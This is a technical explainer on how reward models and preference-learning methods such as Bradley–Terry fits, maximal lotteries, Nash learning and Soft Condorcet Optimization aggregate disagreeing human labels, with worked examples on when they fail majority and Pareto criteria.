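Dropping disputed pairs can favour the majority more strongly than voting does. Suppose three random people judge each colour pair and the developer keeps only unanimous results. A pair with blue survives 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and 77% of the surviving labels favour blue. A reward model fitted to these labels, pooled over enough similar prompts, ranks blue first, whereas one fitted to the same judges' majority votes ranks red first. However, this filtering discards most comparisons with blue and makes people look more united than they are.

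Developers who want to check any of these choices need the individual labels, but *Whose Gold?* notes that datasets which keep them are scarce. In one dataset used in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), only a small subset of comparisons had several independent judgments, and in another, reward models served as the voters. The instructions given to labellers also affect what a majority label estimates. Many projects ask annotators to apply a rubric, so the majority label estimates which response fits the rubric. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) instead asked 3,603 people in five countries to follow their own opinions, and a majority of such labels estimates what a population prefers.

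### Maximal lotteries

Some methods find a Condorcet winner without fitting a Bradley–Terry model at all. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose the maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s that returns a probability for each response. Let M(i,j) be the number of people who prefer i to j minus the number who prefer j to i. A lottery π is maximal if

Σ_i Σ_j π_i M(i,j) π′_j ≥ 0 for every other lottery π′.

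A lottery π is maximal if a response drawn from it does at least as well on average as one drawn from any other lottery. In the colour example, blue has a margin of +1 against each of the others, so choosing blue with certainty is maximal, and any other lottery loses to it. Red's margin of +5 over green doesn't help red, because blue still beats it.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always returns it. Otherwise, it mixes several responses. In the earlier cycle, A beats B with probability 0.80, B beats C with 0.65, and C beats A with 0.52, so the lottery gives A 32%, B 4% and C 64%. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If A's share against B rises from 0.80 to 0.82, A's probability in the lottery therefore falls from 31.9% to 30.6%. Kim and colleagues list this failure of monotonicity among the rule's drawbacks.

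They also object that the rule is all-or-nothing. With two responses, one goes from never appearing to always appearing when its support rises from just under half of the population to just over half. In the colour example, the 40% of people who prefer red never get it. Kim and colleagues propose a method that gives more weight to each group's favourite and lets the user adjust the trade-off between proportionality and choosing the Condorcet winner.

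Linear programming finds a maximal lottery in polynomial time, but it requires a list of the responses and an estimate of every margin. This is practical for a leaderboard. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) starts with 174,000 human votes on 33 language models but analyzes only 15 of the models, so that each demographic group has enough linked comparisons. Nobody can list every response a language model might write, so training one requires approximating the lottery.

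Maura-Rivero and colleagues used such an approximation, Self-Play Preference Optimization, in their Gemma experiment. They drew 2,048 simulated labels from the five colour rankings, or about 680 per pair. The method gave blue a probability close to one, while ordinary RLHF gave almost all the probability to red. When the researchers removed green, both methods chose blue. When the preferences of three groups formed a cycle, Self-Play Preference Optimization chose each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on an arbitrary one.

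### Nash learning from human feedback

Self-Play Preference Optimization is one of several methods related to Nash learning from human feedback. In these methods, a developer trains a preference model instead of a reward model. The preference model takes two responses and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. Two language models then play a game that each wins by producing the preferred response. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can improve its chance of winning by changing only its own behaviour.

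*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, without ties, an equilibrium in which a model always gives the same response exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. The equilibrium is then unique, and the model returns that winner. If there is no Condorcet winner, the model randomizes among at least three responses.

This can work even if the preference model's probabilities are inaccurate. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) considers games whose payoff is a function Ψ of the preference probability. Such a game always returns the Condorcet winner if and only if Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every t above one half and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below it. A distortion that keeps each probability on the correct side of one half therefore does not change this result. Sampling error can still move a 60% majority below one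 half, so the method needs enough labels, on the same prompt or similar ones, to tell which response the majority prefers.

The guarantee also assumes no penalty for moving away from the original language model. In practice, developers include one, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the algorithms it discusses aim for the equilibrium of the penalised game. With β now standing for the strength of the penalty, that equilibrium satisfies

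π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/β),

where π_ref is the original model and P(y ≻ π) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from π. Suppose that the original model names the three colours equally often. At β = 0.1, the equilibrium gives blue 64%, red 31% and green 5%. Above β ≈ 0.43, red becomes more likely than blue, because green then makes up more than a fifth of the responses. This is the same threshold at which the Bradley–Terry fit switched from blue to red.

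*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) measures a policy's distance from equilibrium by the duality gap, which depends on how well the best possible opponent does against it. An opponent that always said blue would beat the β = 0.1 policy 53.6% of the time, whereas no opponent can beat the unpenalised equilibrium policy more than half the time. Nash learning also has the practical drawback that it gives no single score per response, so choosing the best of N samples means comparing them in pairs.

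### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, keep a single number for each item but change the loss. If N(i,j) labels prefer i to j, the method minimises

Σ_{i≠j} N(i,j) σ((θ_j − θ_i)/τ),

where θ is the rating and the temperature τ controls how sharply the curve rises. A label that contradicts the ratings adds close to 1 when the gap is large, and a label that agrees adds close to 0. The loss is therefore a smooth count of contradicted labels. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, the cost of a contradiction keeps growing with the gap.

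Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the two terms for a pair sum to N(j,i) + M(i,j)σ((θ_j − θ_i)/τ). A Condorcet winner has a positive margin against every other item, so raising its rating always lowers the loss. The ratings must stay within a fixed range, so at the global minimum the Condorcet winner has the highest rating allowed (Theorem 1 in the paper).

The theorem allows a tie at the top. In the colour example, if the rating range is narrower than about 2.9τ, the loss is lowest when red and blue both have the maximum rating. With τ = 1 and a range from 0 to 100, blue gets 100, red about 51 and green 0. Lanctot and colleagues tested the same five rankings under other names, and gradient descent found the majority order every time.

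Unlike the majority-vote loss, this loss does not need several labels on the same prompt. The margins add up across prompts that share their ratings, so one label on each of 101 wordings of the colour question is as informative as 101 labels on one wording. If the optimiser finds the global minimum, these labels put blue first about 96% of the time.

That condition is the main weakness, because the loss is not convex and gradient descent can stop at a worse solution. In tests on 12,680 sets of rankings from elections, sports and other sources, gradient descent put an existing Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of cases with up to 500 alternatives, depending on the number of alternatives, and in 56% of cases with more than 500. A branch-and-bound method can approximate the global minimum to any chosen tolerance, but it may take exponential time, and it became numerically unstable with five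 or more alternatives. A convex loss that the researchers tried always converges, but it puts red first on the colour rankings.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a broader programme of building voting rules into losses in this way. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) treats each game as a voter and ranks 16 candidates with Soft Condorcet Optimization, because an exact search would have to cover about 2.1 × 10¹³ orderings. These applications rate a fixed list of candidates, and Lanctot and colleagues did not test the loss on a reward model.

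## Reward functions that cannot take every value

The proofs so far assume an unrestricted reward. Reward models for language do not have one, and their training data usually has too few comparisons per response to fit one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast reward modelling with a chatbot leaderboard on which 130 models took part in an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each. A response in a reward model's training data typically appears in one comparison, so N responses have about N/2 labels. An unrestricted fit to such data would determine only that each winner scores above its loser. Developers therefore compute the reward from features that responses share, which also lets them score new responses.

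The simplest reward of this kind is linear. A language model turns a prompt and a response into a list x of d numbers, called features or an embedding, and the reward is

r = θ·x = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d.

A developer who freezes the language model and trains only its last layer is fitting exactly this. At the minimum of the loss there is now one equation per feature instead of one per response:

Σ_{i<j} m_ij [p(i,j) − σ(r_i − r_j)](x_i − x_j) = 0.

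An unrestricted reward is the special case in which every response has its own feature. With fewer features, the fit need not match each response's win total, so it need not follow the Borda order.

### A linear fit can contradict everybody

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* introduced the study of this setting under the name "linear social choice". Each labeller ranks all the responses by their own linear reward, but the fitted reward can still violate Pareto optimality by ranking one response above another that every labeller prefers. An unrestricted reward fitted to complete rankings cannot do this, because it orders responses by Borda score, and the response that every labeller prefers has the higher score.

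Theorem 3.1 in the paper covers many losses besides Bradley–Terry. It applies to any loss that is not minimised at a reward gap of zero and is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing as the rewards disagree more with a label. Minimising such a loss guarantees neither Pareto optimality nor agreement with a strict majority ranking, even when a linear reward could express that ranking.

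The proof starts with three responses on which two groups of labellers hold opposite rankings. It then adds a near-copy of each response, and places one copy so that both groups prefer it to its original. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that a single copy is enough. Here is a four-response version with numbers:

| Response | Features | Reward for two thirds of labellers, θ = (1, 2) | Reward for one third, θ = (−1, 0) | Fitted reward, θ ≈ (0.329, 0.210) |
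|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 0.867 |
| B | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.539 |
| C | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |
| D | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everybody prefers C to D, but the fit ranks D higher. It also misses the strict majority ranking A, B, C, D, which the first group's own coefficients would reproduce. The two groups disagree on the four comparisons between A or B and C or D, and on A against B. Those five comparisons involve large feature differences and largely determine θ. The comparison between C and D involves a difference a hundred times smaller, so getting it wrong costs almost nothing extra. (The printed proof gives (1, 1) as the majority's coefficients, which would rank the copy below its original. A large enough second coefficient repairs it.)

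A reward gap of 0.001 between two nearly identical responses would do little harm, but the fitted θ also scores responses that no labeller saw. For example, both groups give a new response with features (−3, 3) a reward of 3 and prefer it to D, while the fitted model gives it −0.36 and predicts that it would beat D only 41% of the time. The model's error on the training data is small, but it arises because the fitted reward changes incorrectly along one direction in feature space, so the error is larger for responses further along that direction.

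### What single labels and majority votes still recover

Training on majority-vote labels fixes part of this problem. If the majorities form a strict ranking that some linear reward can express, the fit recovers that ranking (Theorem 3.6 in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*). The log 2 argument used earlier for single labels still applies, because if a reward orders every pair correctly, multiplying its coefficients by a large number brings the total loss close to zero. In classification, such labels are called separable. The recovery result also holds when each pair has only one label.

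However, a ridge penalty and gradient flow from zero, which kept the unrestricted fit in order, can both put a linear one in the wrong order. An example adapted from Hollender and Kraiczy has A at (1, 0), B at (−0.1, 0.1) and C at (0, 0), with labels in the order A, B, C. The coefficients (0.5, 1) express this ranking. But the first gradient step from zero moves θ in the direction of the summed differences between winners and losers:

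(1.1, −0.1) + (1, 0) + (−0.1, 0.1) = (2, 0).

This puts B below C. Much longer training would correct the mistake, but a penalty of (λ/2)(θ₁² + θ₂²) makes it permanent if λ is above about 0.015. At that value θ₁ and θ₂ both equal log 21, and B and C tie. Hollender and Kraiczy describe a limit on the size of θ as a budget, which the fit uses for the comparisons that reduce the loss most. Disagreement between labellers has a similar effect, because it penalises large reward gaps on the disputed pairs.

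A Condorcet winner has less protection than an expressible ranking. Suppose there is one feature and each pair has one label, in the order A, B, C, D, E:

| Response | Feature | Reward with coefficient 1 | Reward with the fitted coefficient, −0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 0.85 |
| C | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| D | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.09 |
| E | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.08 |

A beats every other response, and any positive coefficient puts it first. The slope of the log-likelihood at zero is half the sum of the differences between winners' and losers' features. A's four wins contribute 1.33 to that sum, B's three wins contribute −2.67, and the remaining three labels contribute −0.04. The slope is therefore

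(1.33 − 2.67 − 0.04)/2 = −0.69.

The log-likelihood is concave, so the coefficient that maximizes it is negative, and A comes last. A ridge penalty shrinks the coefficient without changing its sign, and gradient flow started at zero immediately gives the coefficient the same wrong sign.

These data have exactly one label per pair, as Xiao and colleagues assume, so their theorem does not extend to linear rewards. Using majority votes would not help either, because the labels would be the same if the entire population ranked the responses A, B, C, D, E. The proof for unrestricted rewards raises the winner's reward while leaving the others unchanged. That step fails here because a single coefficient controls all five rewards, and making A's wins more probable makes B's wins over C, D and E less probable. Even a method that minimised the number of contradicted labels would put A last, since a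 negative coefficient matches six labels and a positive one matches four.

Sometimes no linear reward can put the Condorcet winner first. In an example from *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, six responses have feature vectors one unit from the origin, in both directions along each of three axes. A seventh has the feature vector (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). A linear reward with weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ gives the seventh response (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)/4. This is always below the largest of |θ₁|, |θ₂| and |θ₃|, which is the reward of one of the other six. Three labellers with linear rewards each put a different response first and the seventh second. The seventh beats each of the others by at least two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner.

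### A Copeland rule for linear rewards

Majority-vote labels satisfied Pareto optimality when the reward was unrestricted and every labeller ranked all the responses. With linear rewards, no rule that uses only these labels can guarantee it. Theorem 3.7 in the same paper proves this with nine responses, four features and five labellers. One response beats all the others by majority, but no linear reward can rank it first, so any rule must rank another response above it. For each response that a rule might choose instead, Ge and colleagues construct five rankings that produce the same majorities and in which every labeller prefers the Condorcet winner to that response. Since the rule uses only the majorities, it makes the same choice for all these sets of rankings and violates Pareto optimality in at least one of them.

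Their alternative also uses the unanimous preferences, by considering only linear rewards that agree with all of them. It fills the ranking from the top. First place goes to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that such a reward can put first. Second place goes to the highest-scoring response that can come next, and so on. A linear program checks whether a response can take a given place, and the number of programs grows with the square of the number of responses. The ranking satisfies Pareto optimality, recovers any strict majority ranking that a linear reward can express, and puts first any response that more than half of the labellers rank first. The rule also produces a θ, which can score new responses.

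The rule still does not guarantee that a Condorcet winner ranks first, since a linear reward may be unable to put that response first, or may do so only by contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule also needs several labels per pair. With only one, every preference looks unanimous, so the rule returns a reward only if some linear reward fits all the labels. Ge and colleagues present their results as theoretical and did not try to outperform existing training methods.

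### Polynomials and small neural networks

Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether a more flexible reward function would solve the problem. They treat each labeller as a written principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, that is applied to every comparison. The violation is more troubling in this setting because a response could be both less helpful and more harmful than another and still receive the higher reward.

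Their Theorem 1 shows that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can fail in the same way. The example needs only two features, x and y, and three labellers, two of whom care only about x and one only about y. Except for one near-copy, the responses can be ordered so that each has more x and less y than the last, so the two sides disagree about every pair of them. The responses lie in a line pattern that makes −x − y the only polynomial of the permitted degree that matches the best unrestricted rewards. The near-copy has slightly more of both features than its original, so all three labellers prefer it to the original. But −x − y gives it a lower reward, and so does the fitted polynomial if the copy is close enough.

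The construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses for degree d, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For a fixed set of responses, a polynomial of high enough degree could match any rewards, which would restore the result for unrestricted reward functions. The failure returns when there are more responses than the polynomial can fit, which is always true of the possible responses to a prompt.

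Theorem 3 extends the failure of Pareto optimality to neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. For every width of two or more, there is a bound on parameter size under which some dataset produces a violation. Two of the three labellers share one ranking, so the same reversal also contradicts the majority. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that deeper networks and transformers of fixed size fail too. Their proofs rely on carefully placed near-copies, so they show that failures exist but not how often they would occur in ordinary data.

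### Spreading the comparisons evenly

Changing the data works better than enlarging these models. With a linear reward, a labeller's choice between two responses depends only on the difference between the responses' feature vectors. Hollender and Kraiczy consider an ideal dataset in which these differences all have the same length and their directions cover the sphere evenly. They prove that if at least two labellers differ, the fit is then Pareto optimal for every pair of responses, including pairs that nobody compared (Theorem 4). The proof uses the fact that if θ contradicted a unanimous preference, rotating it towards that preference would lower every labeller's loss.

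For the Bradley–Terry loss there is a shorter argument, which also gives the answer explicitly. Let labellers of type i make up a share w_i of the population, and let v_i be their coefficients, scaled to length 1. Setting the gradient to zero gives

∫ x σ(θ·x) dx = Σ_i w_i ∫_{v_i·x > 0} x dx,

where x runs over all directions. By symmetry, the left side is a positive multiple of θ, and each integral on the right is the same positive multiple of v_i. The fitted θ therefore points in the direction of Σ w_i v_i, the average of the labellers' own directions. If everybody prefers one response to another, the average does too. In the four-response example, evenly spread comparisons would give a θ proportional to about (−0.04, 0.60), which correctly ranks C above D.

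An average does not always follow the majority, though. Suppose 60% of labellers care only about the first feature and 40% only about the second, so that θ is proportional to (0.6, 0.4). If one response has 1 more of the first feature than another and 2 less of the second, 60% prefer it, but its reward is lower by an amount proportional to 0.2. Agreement with the majority fails in this ideal setting for a broad class of losses (Theorem 5 in the paper). Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that such agreement is desirable here. With two groups, it would require the reward to follow the first group entirely when that group makes up 51% of labellers, and the second entirely when the first makes up 49%. As with the Borda limit, better data make the fit a more faithful average but do not turn it into a majority vote.

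Even if the comparisons cover all directions evenly, the Bradley–Terry fit can violate Pareto optimality when the difference vectors vary in length. Hollender and Kraiczy give a case with two weighted labellers in which the lengths follow an ellipse. A developer can remove this problem by scaling every difference vector to length 1 before computing the loss, which leaves each linear labeller's preferences unchanged. Covering all directions is much harder, because embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions and there may be no two sensible texts whose features differ in a given direction. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting the existing comparisons or collecting new ones in poorly covered directions, but do not establish how many comparisons this would take.

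### How far a linear reward falls short

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* takes the features and labels as they are and measures how much a linear reward would have to change to meet the conditions. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy give each response c its own correction, called slack:

r(c) = θ·x_c + ε_c.

A linear program minimises the total slack Σ|ε_c|, keeping every coefficient between −1 and 1. A response preferred to another unanimously or by a majority must have a reward at least η higher. If the majorities contain a cycle, the program first orders the responses by number of majority defeats and drops the majorities that contradict this order. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so it comes first in the order and keeps all its constraints. The corrected reward therefore satisfies Pareto optimality, reproduces any strict majority ranking and puts any Condorcet winner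 first, for any features.

The paper also gives an exact test of whether a linear reward can meet the constraints without slack. No linear reward can do so if and only if some non-negative weights, not all zero, make the weighted differences between winners' and losers' features add up to zero. In the one-feature example, A's win over B has a difference of 1 and B's win over C has a difference of −0.88. Weights of 0.88 and 1 cancel them, so no coefficient works. A linear reward can express any ranking of up to d + 1 responses if their features are in general position, meaning without special alignments.

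The size of the slack is harder to interpret than whether any is needed. If θ is set to zero, the slack needed for m responses is at most η⌊m²/4⌋, which can be made arbitrarily small by shrinking η. In the worst case, the slack must be at least half this bound.

A new response has no slack, so a developer can deploy only the linear part, which the guarantees do not cover. A second program therefore adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for each pair on which θ·x alone falls short of the margin. The penalty relaxes an exact count of the misordered pairs, which would need slower integer programming. In the one-feature example, none of these versions recovers A. Both linear programs choose a negative coefficient, and so does the exact count for large λ, because a negative coefficient misorders four pairs instead of six.

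Nasipuri and colleagues compared the methods on rankings from a study of democratic deliberation, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 questions with 2,000 statements in total, represented each statement by 768 features, and then repeated the test with fewer features. The table gives the share of constraints that the linear part broke:

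| Features | All pairs, second program | All pairs, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs, second program | Unanimous pairs, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1.4% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| 500 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| 250 | 20.6% | 23.9% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| 150 | 23.5% | 25.7% | 9.3% | 8.3% |

With all the features, the second program cut violations by about 16 percentage points. This advantage shrank quickly as features were removed, and in five of the eight runs with fewer features, including some on a smaller sample, Bradley–Terry had the fewest violations of unanimous preferences. The slack also increased as features were removed. With η = 0.00001, a zero coefficient would need a total slack of at most 0.02 for these 500 questions. The first program needed about 10% of that with 768 features and 63% with 150.

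The comparison favours the linear programs in other ways. They optimise directly for the majorities used to score the methods, while the Bradley–Terry model was fitted to all the individual preferences. A fit to majority-vote labels would have been a closer match. The Bradley–Terry coefficients also had to stay between −1 and 1. This limit matters little to a program that requires gaps of only 0.00001, but it can restrict a fit whose loss favours large gaps. The violations were also counted on the pairs used for fitting. Five hundred rankings of four statements impose 1,500 constraints between adjacent statements. Thomas Cover showed that 768 coefficients can satisfy 1,536 constraints with random signs about half the time, so a low error on these pairs is weak evidence that the reward would order new statements correctly.

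On artificial data with 50 responses, 25 features and 11 labellers, the second program again had the fewest violations, and its lead over Bradley–Terry grew as the labellers disagreed more.

### Richer features and cycles

More features let a reward express more rankings, but they also separate responses about which people's combined preferences may be inconsistent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* divides the loss accordingly. Let p be the true preference probability for a pair, q the fitted one, and p̃ the average of p over all pairs that the features cannot tell apart. The loss in excess of the lowest possible value is then

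average of KL(p‖p̃) + average of KL(p̃‖q).

Dong, Yu and Poupart call the first term the embedding loss, which comes from merging different responses. The second term, the agreement cost, remains because a single reward cannot reproduce even the averaged probabilities.

In the example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 2/3. Their features are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). A reward that uses only the first feature cannot separate the first response from the third. A reward that uses both can separate all three, but it cannot fit the probabilities exactly. An exact fit requires the log-odds around the cycle to add up to zero, which is Xing's loop condition, and here they add up to 3 log 2. The condition can also fail when there is no majority cycle, as in Xing's example, so the agreement cost can be positive even when a strict majority ranking exists.

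Dong and colleagues prove that, for nested features and a restricted class of rewards, the excess loss has a lower bound made of two parts. One part falls as features are added, and a lower bound on the other rises. They conclude that an intermediate number of features may be best. They tested this on synthetic data, joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings, and human judgments of chatbot answers (MT-Bench). As they added features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number.

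Although the division is exact, richer features need not make the best attainable fit worse. In the three-response example, using one feature gives an averaged probability of 1/2 on every pair, so the embedding loss is 0.057 per pair of different responses and the agreement cost is zero. With both features, the embedding loss is zero and the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, for an agreement cost of 0.057, so the total is unchanged. If new features are added to the old ones and the function that turns features into rewards is unrestricted, every reward function available before remains available, and the lowest attainable loss cannot rise. The synthetic features were nested in this way, so a minimum in the loss at an intermediate number of features must have another cause, such as gradient descent stopping short of the best fit.

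The total loss is also a poor guide to the winner. In the colour example, features that separate all three colours bring the embedding loss to zero, but the fit still puts red above blue. The November 2026 version of Hollender and Kraiczy's paper proves that, in its ideal setting, their reweighted loss enforces Pareto optimality but can fail to agree with the majority, although Dong and colleagues credit the loss with enforcing both.

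Dong and colleagues also studied repeated training, in which each round makes high-reward responses more common and then refits the features and the reward. Neither part of the loss is guaranteed to shrink. The process can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same reward, since otherwise the next round would change their frequencies. In a synthetic test of ten rounds, the total excess loss increased.

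### Neural networks when there is one true order

The results are more favourable if all the labels come from one underlying reward. Sun and colleagues assume that such a reward exists, that it is a smooth function of a known embedding, and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that a suitable neural network, trained close enough to the lowest possible loss, then learns the preference probabilities as the number of labels n grows. Apart from logarithmic factors and constants, their bound on the error falls as

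n^(−(1+α)β/((1+α)β + d)),

where d is the number of features, β measures the smoothness of the true reward and α describes how the probabilities behave near 0 and 1. With α = 1, β = 2 and 10 features, halving this quantity takes about 11 times as many labels. With 768 features it takes about 2¹⁹³ times as many. The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but it cannot explain why reward models work with the amounts of data that developers have. A real reward may depend on far fewer directions than the embedding contains, which the bound does not use.

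Sun and colleagues require only order consistency for choosing the best of several responses. The fitted rewards must put responses in the same order as the true rewards. They allow labellers to make more mistakes on close pairs, without assuming a particular curve for the error rate, and show that a model that predicts the labels well enough must also get most of the true order right.

"Well enough" is demanding, however. For a model that agrees with at least a share 1 − δε of the labels, the guaranteed share of correctly ordered pairs is

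1 − 4ε − κ − δ,

where κ is the share of pairs on which labellers are not sufficiently reliable. With ε = δ = 0.05, the model must agree with 99.75% of labels, labellers must be right at least 97% of the time on all but a share κ of pairs, and the guarantee is then 75% minus κ. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so no reward model could predict their individual labels nearly that well.

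As an alternative to Bradley–Terry, Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether the labeller chose it. The classifier needs no special structure, and it orders responses correctly when there is one true reward and the responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution. If people want different things, an unrestricted classifier with unlimited data learns each response's weighted Borda score, so in the colour example with equal sampling it would also put red above blue.
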